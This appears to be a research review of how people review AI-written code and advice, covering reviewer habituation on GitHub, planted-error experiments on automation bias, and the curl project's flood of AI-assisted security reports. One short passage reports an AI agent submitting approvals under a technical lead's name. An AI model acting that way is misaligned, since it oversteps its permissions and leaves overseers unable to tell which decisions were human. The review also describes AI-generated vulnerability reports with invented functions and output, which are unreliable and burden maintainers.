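Reviewers may have approved more code because the agents improved. This explanation is harder to rule out, because the makers of all four main agents updated them during 2025. To separate the effect of better agents from that of reviewers' experience, Yu and colleagues fitted a model for each reviewer that predicted approval from the date and the number of earlier reviews. Approval was associated with the number of earlier reviews and hardly at all with the date. Among people who reviewed code from several agents, approval of Codex, Copilot and Devin rose by similar amounts, so an improvement in just one of them is unlikely to be the cause.

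But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and 17 reviews provide little data for separating the effect of experience from that of date. Experience may also improve the code. The reviewer is often the person who assigned the agent's task, and such people learn which tasks to give it and how to describe them. Approval would then rise with experience because the submissions had improved.

The main evidence for habituation is that comments fell most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers with good reason to trust agents would approve more often but inspect the code as closely as before. However, reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer inline comments per review, while those with stable approval rates wrote about as many as before. This favours habituation over a simple change in willingness to approve,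 since a reviewer who read everything as closely as before would still find things to comment on.

The drop in average comments per review doesn't settle the matter, because better code also gives reviewers less to remark on, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. Approvals also probably carry fewer comments than other reviews, so the average falls whenever approvals become a larger share of the total. In the extreme case where approvals carried no comments, the shift in verdicts alone would have cut the average from 1.01 to 0.81, nearly the whole drop. The drop in comments therefore adds less to the evidence from verdicts than it appears to.

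Comments also serve purposes other than evaluation. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, sorted the human comments in AIDev by purpose. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, 26% of human comments on agents' work told an AI tool to do something, such as fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on people's work. Some of the missing comments may be instructions that nobody needed to give any more.

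A direct test would measure whether reviewers' detection rates fall as they gain experience.

### Whether the code deserved more trust

*Not All Agents Are Equal* supplies some of the missing information on quality, because it uses the same dataset and covers nearly the same months. It tracked merged pull requests for 90 days and counted how many were reverted. The table lists those revert rates beside the changes in approval that Yu and colleagues found.

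| Author | Early approval rate | Change in approval (points) | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 28.1% | +9.1 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 33.0% | +3.8 | 14.5% |
| Codex | 35.5% | +1.8 | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 39.8% | −1.4 | 11.4% |
| People | – | – | 11.5% |

Only Copilot's change in approval is statistically distinguishable from zero. Copilot also gained the most, although its revert rate was ordinary. If reviewers had been learning which agents wrote the most reliable code, Codex should have gained the most, since projects reverted its changes about half as often as people's. Copilot started with the lowest approval, however, so its reviewers may have been too suspicious at first and then corrected for it. The revert rates are averages for the whole period, so they cannot show whether any agent improved during it.

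*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) examines change over time. It matched 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with as many by people, searched for later bug fixes and traced each one back to the commit that introduced the bug. In every quarter of the projects' development, agents' pull requests were less likely than people's to contain such a commit, but the differences were negligible. The share of agents' pull requests that contained one also fell over time, though only the drop between the second and third quarters was statistically significant. These results modestly support the view that reviewers' trust in agents' code is justified. However, recent changes have had less time for their bugs to surface, so some decline would appear anyway unless every change was tracked for the same length of time.

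*Will It Survive?* (2026) likewise concludes that agents' code does not need more changes than people's. It also cites studies that found more repairs to agents' code, and suggests that the results may differ partly because the studies counted different things over different periods.

Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for a problem that counts of reverts and bug fixes can easily miss, namely new code that does the same job as an existing function in different words. If a developer later fixes a bug in one version, the other keeps it. Huang and colleagues compared each new function in a pull request with every function already in the codebase, leaving out those that the author had only moved or renamed. They scored the pull request by its closest match:

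Redundancy = the highest value of cos(v(f), v(g)) over all new functions f and existing functions g

Here v(f) is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent the function f, and the cosine measures how similar two such lists are, with a maximum of 1. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.287, compared with 0.153 for people's. These figures come from 617 pull requests to one project, crewAI, so other projects may differ.

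Huang and colleagues also ran an emotion classifier on reviewers' comments in 3,858 pull requests to Python projects. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral or joyful, and less often angry or disgusted, than comments on people's work. Huang and colleagues conclude that plausible-looking code lowers reviewers' guard. They may be right, but they did not test whether the redundant pull requests in particular got milder comments. Reviewers may also see little point in being angry with a machine, and the classifier would probably rate as neutral the orders that Duma and colleagues counted.

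The redundancy finding still weakens the case that growing trust was justified, because agents' code can be reverted as often as people's yet be worse in ways that take longer to cause problems. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automated quality checker on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and similarly concluded that acceptance is not a reliable sign of quality.

The evidence suggests that reviewers did relax, and that some of this was reasonable. Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers, having a second person check long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside later defects, but they tested none of these measures. Rotation would bring in less habituated reviewers if habituation is the problem, but it would waste what the previous reviewers had learned about working with an agent. Showing reviewers the defects in changes they approved seems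 useful whether they relaxed through habituation or because of what they had learned.

### More reviews, lighter reviews

Agarwal and colleagues found that human review of agents' pull requests became more common over time, which they describe as the opposite of habituation. In the 2,860 public repositories they traced up to February 2026, the share of agents' merged pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%, close to the steady 14% for people's pull requests. Median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours.

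The two findings can both be true. Yu and colleagues looked only at reviews that took place, whereas Agarwal and colleagues counted how many pull requests were reviewed. More pull requests can get a review while each review becomes lighter. The study periods also overlap by only about three months, so projects may have become stricter after Yu and colleagues' data end.

How often agents' pull requests get independent review depends heavily on who counts as a reviewer. Averaged over projects in Agarwal and colleagues' sample, someone other than the author took part in reviewing 48.0% of people's merged pull requests. For agents' pull requests, the figure is 25.4% if the person who set the agent to work counts as the author, and 65.5% if the agent counts as the author and that person as an independent reviewer. Both views are defensible, because the person can catch bugs in code they did not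 write but is badly placed to notice that the task itself was a mistake.

In other counts, people were involved in reviewing agents' code about as much as human-written code, or more. In the repositories that Duma and colleagues compared, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. These results are consistent with habituation, because reviewers could start out stricter with agents and still relax over time.

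### AI projects up to mid-2026

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) give more recent figures in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, which also proposes audits of AI companies. They analysed merged pull requests in 2,135 open-source AI repositories from October 2025 to June 2026, with the first quarter of 2024 as a baseline. They singled out 42 "fleet" accounts, each with at least 300 pull requests merged in a single quarter. These accounts' pull requests are mass-produced, but Bodkin and colleagues did not check whether AI wrote them.

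| Pull requests | Human review rate, early 2024 | Human review rate, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI use detected | – | 71% | – | 1.4 |
| Mass-produced | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The review rates are less alarming than they look. Weighting repositories by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests removes the gap between pull requests with and without detected AI use. The lower rate for AI work therefore seems to come from projects that merge a lot of it for their size. Much of the steep drop in review of mass-produced pull requests also comes from repositories that became active later. In repositories active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of mass-produced pull requests in June 2026.

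The fall in comments is more robust, and it also appears in repositories that were active throughout. It partly reflects longer pull requests. Among reviewed pull requests with no detected AI use, average length grew from about 370 changed lines to about 600, while comments per pull request fell by only a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.10. Pull requests with detected AI use drew about as many comments (1.11) but were longer, at about 770 lines.

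Reviewers thus seem to write roughly the same number of comments on a pull request whether or not it shows signs of AI use, but when it does, those comments cover more code. A change twice as long doesn't always need twice as many comments, especially if a program generated some of the files, and Bodkin and colleagues did not exclude generated files. They could also detect AI use only where it left a trace, such as a signature in a commit. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests had such a trace, but many of the others probably contained AI-written code too.

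### Private repositories

Most commercial code is in private repositories, where review may be developing differently. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with a human review fell by 21 percentage points, while in public projects it held steady or rose. Volunteer maintainers can leave a stranger's pull request unanswered for months, but an employee who does that to a colleague delays planned work, and so is under more pressure to approve. Colleagues can also discuss a change in person or by chat, which leaves no comment for researchers to count.

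Even full access to a company's repository would not always show who had reviewed the code. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reports that an agent at one London start-up had submitted approvals under the technical lead's name. Neither GitHub's records nor the lead's own notes showed which of these approvals reflected a human decision.

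## Experiments that plant errors in machine output

Repository records and surveys cannot provide a detection rate because they leave out errors that nobody noticed. Clinical trials can have the same problem. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists made fewer errors with the help of AMIE, a medical language model. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented details) in 6.5% of its responses. Because that figure relies on their own reports, it may leave out hallucinations they missed.

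The usual solution is to plant known errors in work that researchers have already checked. Gan and Gan advise including clean items as well and counting false alarms, since a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. They measure skill with a standard statistic, the sensitivity index:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of clean items has a d′ of 1.645. If the same reviewer became more suspicious and flagged 20% of clean items, they would catch 78.9% of errors with no gain in skill.

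An experiment that plants errors measures detection only of the kinds of error it plants. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. The scores would probably have been lower if more of the planted errors had been omissions, and it is unknown how the mix of planted errors compares with the mix in real papers.

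### A coding agent with hidden defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that made planned mistakes. Most participants rated their Python as intermediate. Each did two rounds of three short tasks. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one silent defect and one visible failure that the automatic checks caught, in an order that varied between participants. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

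In the billing task, the agent had to write a function that takes a list of charges and works out what each member owes. The function should add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. In the version with the silent defect, the code ignored refunds too. It passed the checks, and rerunning the supplied example might not expose the fault. A test with a cancelled charge would not expose it either, because the code handled those correctly. If a participant entered an approved charge of 50 and a refund of 50 for the same member, the code would return 50 instead of 0. The participant would then have to notice the wrong total, correct the refund rule and test the code again.

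Nine of the 12 people who encountered this defect resolved it. Only one of 12 resolved the hardest defect, which was in a function that merged overlapping classes in the same room. One comparison used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so the code counted two classes as overlapping when one started exactly as the other ended. Because success varied so widely between defects, the average detection rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

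Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). Between rounds, they saw the results of their first three solutions. That feedback may have caused the improvement, but practice could have too, and the study had no comparison group without feedback. Participants ran extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but more of their checks were relevant to the task in the second.

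Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks with a silent defect:

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Resolved it | 26 |

Participants resolved two more defects without a targeted test, which brings the total to 28 of 71, or 39%. The biggest drop was between checking at all and checking something relevant. In 23 tasks, participants did only generic checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, they had evidence of the defect in front of them but didn't realise what it meant.

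Participants who missed a defect usually didn't realize it. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence on these tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 after the feedback. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for caught defects and 3.49 for missed ones. This gives some support to surveys that ask reviewers how thorough they were, as Newman and colleagues' did, but little to surveys that ask how good the result was.

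Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. The longer time includes fixing the defect and retesting the code, so it doesn't prove that slower reviewers catch more. Skill seemed to matter. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

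### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came between the two. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly restores scrutiny and that a single success is enough to make it fade. That would be a very fast form of the habituation that Yu and colleagues inferred from rising approval rates on GitHub.

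The samples are small, with 24 tasks from 12 people and 11 from six, and the difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. The paper's overall percentages imply 14 catches after a visible failure, but the counts for the two groups add up to 13. If the missing catch belongs in the smaller group, that group's rate would double.

A bigger problem is that participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If a failure made people more careful for a while and the effect then wore off, detection should fall back to about 39%, not to 9%. Something else, such as harder tasks, weaker programmers or chance, probably lowered the result in the smaller group. Adjusting for task difficulty didn't remove the gap, but six people are too few to rule out weaker programmers or chance. Overall,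 participants resolved 40% of the silent defects that came after a visible failure, about the same as before one.

### Wrong statements that look right

Some researchers hope to lighten review by having people read short statements about what code should do instead of the code itself. One form is the assertion, a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, could judge assertions written by older OpenAI models. Each judged ten assertions, about half of them wrong. The researchers chose errors that the models had made on their own and confirmed that each was wrong, so the errors are more natural than most planted ones.

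Participants flagged 49% of the incorrect assertions, but also 26% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. They did better than chance, but much worse than a reviewer who catches half the errors while wrongly flagging only 5% of the correct assertions. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

The most deceptive assertion tested a function that returns the elements two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function should return [1], but the assertion gave [1, 1] as the expected result because it kept duplicates from the first list. Only 10% of participants who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion for the same function accepted it.

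When ten other programmers thought aloud while doing similar tasks, they often checked an assertion part by part against the function's description. This works well when a requirement is missing, but less well when every requirement seems to be there and the fault is in the logic.

People took 123 seconds on average to reject a wrong assertion and 97 to accept one. Nobody had to repair anything, so this is better evidence than the coding tasks that catching an error takes longer. It still doesn't show that making people slow down would help. Unlike in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, neither programming experience nor Python expertise predicted who did well.

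### When doctors review AI drafts and advice

Ordinary prose has no automatic tests, so a reader has to find every error. In a 2025 simulation, primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, some with planted errors. Most of the physicians missed serious mistakes, according to Medical Economics. A physician who overlooked one error counts the same here as one who overlooked them all, so the finding doesn't give a detection rate. Answering patients is part of these physicians' normal work, so the problem isn't confined to programmers working on unfamiliar code.

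In practice, doctors have been less willing to send AI drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians made little use of the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing before being sent. But edits don't show that doctors catch errors, because a doctor can shorten a reply and soften its tone without noticing that the medical advice is wrong.

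More experiments have tested automation bias with short pieces of advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
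|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The table overstates the harm from wrong suggestions because it compares them with right suggestions, which probably improved the ratings, rather than with no suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals with an unaided baseline. Wrong AI advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy well below that baseline.

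*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar effect on 122 questions that a system passed to people because the AI model was unsure of its answers. The model was wrong on 76 of them. People who saw its output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time, so they added least where independent judgement was most needed.

Other results are more encouraging. *Black Box Warning*, an article about AI in infectious-disease medicine, cites an older study of automated heart-trace readings in which clinicians accepted only a quarter of the incorrect diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine used online crowd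 workers, who earn more by working fast and had no stake in the answers.

Motivation and expertise therefore probably explain some of the bias that laboratories measure, but they can't explain all of it, because the radiologists were experts doing a familiar task. They may have had good reason to trust the eleventh suggestion after ten correct ones in a row.

### Rare errors and long sessions

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 57 students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of these cells on average. As cancerous cells became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose. The students knew the proportions in advance,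 so surprise at the rare cases doesn't explain the misses.

Adding people doesn't necessarily help. If each person has a probability p of spotting a cancerous cell, independently of the others, the probability that a majority of three will spot it is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If p is 70%, the majority does better than one person, at 78%. If p is 48.9%, as it was for these students, the majority does slightly worse, at 48.4%. Epping and colleagues also found this in the data. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, misses became more common as they increased the number of votes per image from one to seven.

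Code review usually works differently, because one reviewer's objection can hold up a change. Under that rule, three independent reviewers who each detect 48.9% of errors would together catch 87%. They would also produce more false alarms, and the 87% is too high if they tend to miss the same errors.

Vigilance also declines during a session. *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020), a review, reports that performance on a wide range of tasks drops substantially within laboratory sessions of 30 to 60 minutes. *Readability Research* (2021) distinguishes this decline from ordinary fatigue and associates it with simple items, a fast pace and few targets. Skimming dozens of small pull requests fits this description much better than working through one difficult change. Many of the laboratory tasks are boring and undemanding, so it is unclear how far the results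 apply to busy office workers.

Research on AI output has barely tested either effect. Kaufman and Murali limited each person to ten assertions after participants in a small pilot began to lose attention beyond that number. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did better in the second half of the session, but they had received feedback by then. Neither study varied the error rate, which was high in both. Half of Kaufman and Murali's assertions were wrong, as were two thirds of the coding agent's first solutions. Even the radiologists received wrong suggestions for 12 of 50 images.

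If people miss more errors in code when errors are rare, as they do with cell images, reviewers who receive mostly sound changes will catch a smaller share of errors than participants did in these experiments. But participants may also have caught fewer errors than they would have if more had been at stake. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said they would have checked more carefully if the task had mattered.

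Software teams have long tried to limit how many lines an inspector reads in an hour because they believe inspectors who read faster find fewer faults. Neither of these programming studies varied reading speed, so they provide no basis for setting such a limit when reviewing AI-written code.

### Attempts to raise detection

Explanations have done poorly as a remedy. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, some assertions came with a comment in plain English, but even accurate comments didn't significantly improve judgements. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions made participants more confident than they were with no comment, but their accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% without one. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a similar failure among physicians. After seeing a biased answer from a language model, they often kept their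 original diagnosis or changed it for the worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect.

Better displays of an agent's work have had mixed results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company judged answers from an agent that searches the web. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants saw the agent's ordinary log for some tasks and, for others, an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps.

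Participants who spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. But accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, a difference of two judgements out of 48. Participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to this confidence, because they followed the agent's own log even when it wrongly recorded a requirement as met.

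Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, tested whether labelling code as AI-assisted makes reviewers more wary. In the experiment, 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs, with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and use of AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of comments.

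The experiment is large, and its null result is credible for engineers who nearly all use AI themselves. However, Butler and colleagues counted comments rather than how many planted bugs reviewers found, and they couldn't tell how many participants had noticed the label. Reviewers did rate identical code lower when its author was labeled junior, but they didn't comment on it more either.

Having reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer looks more promising. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in an image, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. Across 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a clinically relevant threshold only 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38.

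The study reports a 7% rate of automation bias (38 out of 560), but the 560 include cases where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate must have been higher among cases where wrong advice could have overturned a correct judgement. It is therefore misleading to credit deciding first with the whole difference between the 7% and the radiologists' results. The physicians diagnosing blood diseases also answered before they saw the model's output, and some still changed their answers for the worse.

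Time pressure did not change how often the pathologists accepted bad advice (7%), but it made their estimates less accurate when they accepted it. This suggests that more time would reduce the size of the errors caused by automation bias, but not their frequency. The study used descriptive statistics for these comparisons, and with only 38 cases it could easily have missed a moderate effect on frequency.

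Accountability is harder to assess because the programming experiments didn't vary it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes that whoever checks an agent's work should not benefit from its approval. It also suggests rotating people between tasks, adding deliberate friction and monitoring reviewers for signs of careless approval. These proposals are reasonable, but monitoring may be difficult. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' gaze and heart activity, and neither reliably predicted who would catch a defect. Pauses in typing were a better sign. On tasks where participants resolved the defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. A company that measured keyboard activity might therefore penalise its most careful reviewers.

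Changing the feedback people received produced the clearest improvement. In a second experiment, Epping and colleagues had 290 users of a medical labelling app sort cell images for small prizes. Some images had known answers, and users learned immediately whether they had judged those correctly. These feedback images were mixed in with unlabelled ones, one fifth of which showed cancerous cells. When one fifth of the feedback images were also cancerous, individual users missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled set. When half were cancerous, users missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

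Epping and colleagues also asked some users for a probability instead of a yes or no. They then corrected each person's estimates, averaged nine of them, and corrected the average. Both corrections used the formula

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

where p is the original estimate and f the corrected one. The images with known answers determine α and β. If α and β were both 1, for instance, an estimate of 35% would become 59%, and the image would count as cancerous. Without balanced feedback, the majority of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. The corrected averages missed about 9%, with only about 3% false alarms.

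A software team could try something similar by planting known defects in the review queue, asking reviewers for the probability that each change is faulty, and telling them afterwards which defects they missed. The team would also learn its detection rate. Nobody in these studies tried this on code, where each item would take more time to review. Users of the app could judge hundreds of cell images in a contest, whereas Dissanayake and colleagues' participants needed several minutes for a single short function. The team would also have to make sure that nobody merged the planted defects.

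## Security reports to the curl project

People who receive reports of security flaws have to work out for themselves whether each report is true, unlike researchers who plant defects in an experiment and so know the right answers. The reports are usually about code that the public already relies on. curl, an open-source program and library for transferring data over the internet, has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and online services. Anyone can tell its maintainers that they have found a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

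Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and works on it full time, has described the effect of AI on these reports in blog posts and in a weekly email called *Daniel's week*. This is one participant's account, but the curl team publishes the reports once it has dealt with them, so outsiders can check its judgements.

### Invented reports and the end of payment

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the curl project handled security reports in September 2025. People submitted them privately through HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws. A fund called the Internet Bug Bounty paid people who found real flaws, with the amount depending on severity. The project had received almost 600 reports in a little over six years and was getting three or four a week.

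The confirmation rate, the share of reports that describe a real vulnerability, fell from about 15% to below 5% as people began submitting language model output without checking it. In a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg examined one such report. The function named as the cause did not exist, the crash never happened, and the debugging output was made up.

The curl project received nine security reports in the last full week of 2025, and one was real. *Daniel's week* of 27 December 2025 mentions that some of the nine took a long time to disprove, and one was 736 lines long.

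curl stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026. Someone who can produce a report in a minute loses almost nothing by sending it, so even a small chance of a reward makes it worth a try. The project also left HackerOne for GitHub's private reporting form. Within two weeks, according to *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026, fewer reports were arriving, though some were still invented.

GitHub's form worked poorly for curl because it emailed the full text of confidential reports and gave the team no way to publish or label rejected reports, as Stenberg explained in *curl security moves again* (2026). On 1 March, curl returned to HackerOne, still without offering a bounty.

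### Accurate reports at twice the volume

The number of reports rose again in March, and this time most were accurate. In April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) put the confirmation rate at 15% to 16% and the volume at about double that of 2025. Among the reports that were not confirmed as security problems, many more than before described real bugs. Almost every report showed signs of AI use.

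In 2025, fewer than 5% of the reports that curl received described a real vulnerability. In spring 2026, reports arrived about twice as fast, and about 15% were real. Over the same length of time, the team therefore had about twice as many reports to assess and at least six times as many vulnerabilities to fix and announce.

The end of payment may explain part of the lull in February, though the move to GitHub could also have put people off. The lack of a reward does not explain the accurate reports that followed. Skilled people were already getting good results from AI while the bounty was still running. In September 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a list of more than 200 suspected problems, found mostly with the AI tool ZeroPath, and the maintainers made about 50 fixes from it. By the following spring, better tools had probably enabled many more people to do this.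 In an informal poll, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Git, Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend, which curl's rules cannot have caused.

On 14 May 2026, the curl project received 18 security reports within 24 hours. Two years earlier, that many would have taken two months to arrive, according to *Daniel's week* of 18 May 2026. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), published later that month, gives an average of more than one report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on the reports, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours. The team tried to clear each batch immediately because nobody knew when the next would arrive.

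This left less time for reviewing code. In early June 2026, Stenberg apologised to curl's mailing list for not merging more of the waiting pull requests (*Daniel's week*, 5 June 2026).

### What one report takes

In 2025, when curl's security team had seven members, a report went through these steps:

1. Someone on the team sends a first reply, on average within an hour.
2. Several members assess the claim. They run any code that came with the report, question the reporter, and decide whether the behaviour is a security problem, an ordinary bug or neither. This takes between a few hours and several days.
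3. If the vulnerability is real, the team and the reporter work out what triggers it and what damage it could do. They rate its severity as low, medium, high or critical, and write a first patch.
4. The team tests and merges the fix. If the severity is high or critical, it waits until about 48 hours before the next release, so that attackers have little time to study the change.
5. Someone finds the exact commit that introduced the flaw and writes an advisory, which lists the affected versions and explains the danger.
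6. The team gives the flaw a CVE number, its identifier in a public catalogue that security teams everywhere use. It warns the makers of open-source operating systems about a week ahead and publishes everything on release day.

An invented report goes no further than the second step, while a correct one goes through all six. AI tools have made parts of this easier. Many reports now include a reproducer, a script that triggers the flaw, which used to be hard to write and leaves the team with less doubt. Some also include a patch, but Stenberg told his audience that fixing a confirmed flaw is usually the quick part, so a patch saves little time.

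Accurate reports also make the second step harder. A maintainer can reject an invented report by showing that the function doesn't exist or the crash doesn't happen, but if the crash is real, the maintainer has to decide whether it could hurt anyone, which depends on how people use curl. Stenberg finds AI tools poor at judging this, though human reporters are no better. Many recent reports describe combinations of options that real programs are unlikely to use. Because several people run the same tools on the same code, the team also receives duplicates, which are long and still have to be read.

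One disputed report shows how much time a harmless bug can take up. curl accepted certain security certificates for web addresses beginning with a dot, such as ".example.com". The internet's normal address system doesn't allow such names, so to exploit the bug an attacker would already need to have tampered with the user's machine or network. The team fixed the bug in December 2025 but refused to give it a CVE number. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes. MITRE asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June, then ruled in curl's favour on 24 June, more than six months after the bug was reported.

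Stenberg was unwilling to end the dispute by issuing a number, because each new number leads to checks and updates at organisations worldwide that use curl. Refusing therefore makes more work for the team but saves work for others.

### A month with the inbox closed

curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) gave the maintainers' need for rest as the reason. Customers with paid support contracts kept their normal service, and anyone else who found a flaw had to wait until 3 August. The team also postponed the next release by two weeks, to leave time for whatever might have piled up.

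The maintainers felt better within days, according to *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026). They took time off, reviewed pending pull requests, and returned to neglected parts of the code. One person sent a report to Stenberg's private address, and he ignored it. curl is authorised to issue its own CVE numbers, and organisations with that authority must answer within 72 hours for some critical flaws, but no such case came up. No company was worried enough by the closure to buy a support contract.

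The curl team expected a flood of security reports in August. *Daniel's week* of 8 August 2026 counted seven in the first week, one of which identified a real, low-severity vulnerability. Numbers were still low a week later, when *Daniel's week* of 14 August 2026 mentioned an invented report whose sender curl banned.

It is unclear what became of the missing reports. At the spring's rate, at least thirty would have arrived in July, and if people had saved them up, the first week would have been much busier. Some people may have given up or lost interest. Stenberg is on the security teams of several other projects, which had no real slowdown in the same month.

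The closure gave tired people a rest, as intended, but it didn't reduce the load they came back to. In *Daniel's week* of 5 September 2026, Stenberg described a long queue of reports, most of them from Aisle, a company with its own AI analysis tool. The team had stopped assessing reports for a few days to prepare a release in peace. In October, about ten reports a day came in for at least several days.

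Whether it put users at risk is harder to judge. On 15 September, Luna Tong at Anthropic reported the first curl flaw rated high severity since 2023. If a program uploaded data to a malicious server, the server could make curl use memory it had already released and, in the worst case, run the attacker's code on the user's machine. Running that code required so many conditions that a crash was much more likely. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and shortened its release cycle by two weeks. On 14 October it published the fix, along with fixes for 21 less severe vulnerabilities. If Tong had found the flaw in early July, the report would have had to wait a month.

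### Minor flaws in public

Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities as public issues on GitHub. Only high- and critical-severity ones still go to the private inbox. Over 90% of recent submissions were quickly recognisable as below high severity, so the rule makes most of the work public.

Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, argues that the overloaded team needs the change to survive. He acknowledges that each report takes as much work as before, but hopes that more people will share it. He also expects early publication to improve the fixes. Researchers with AI tools already quickly check each newly announced fix for gaps or similar mistakes nearby, and the team would rather hear about those before the release than after it.

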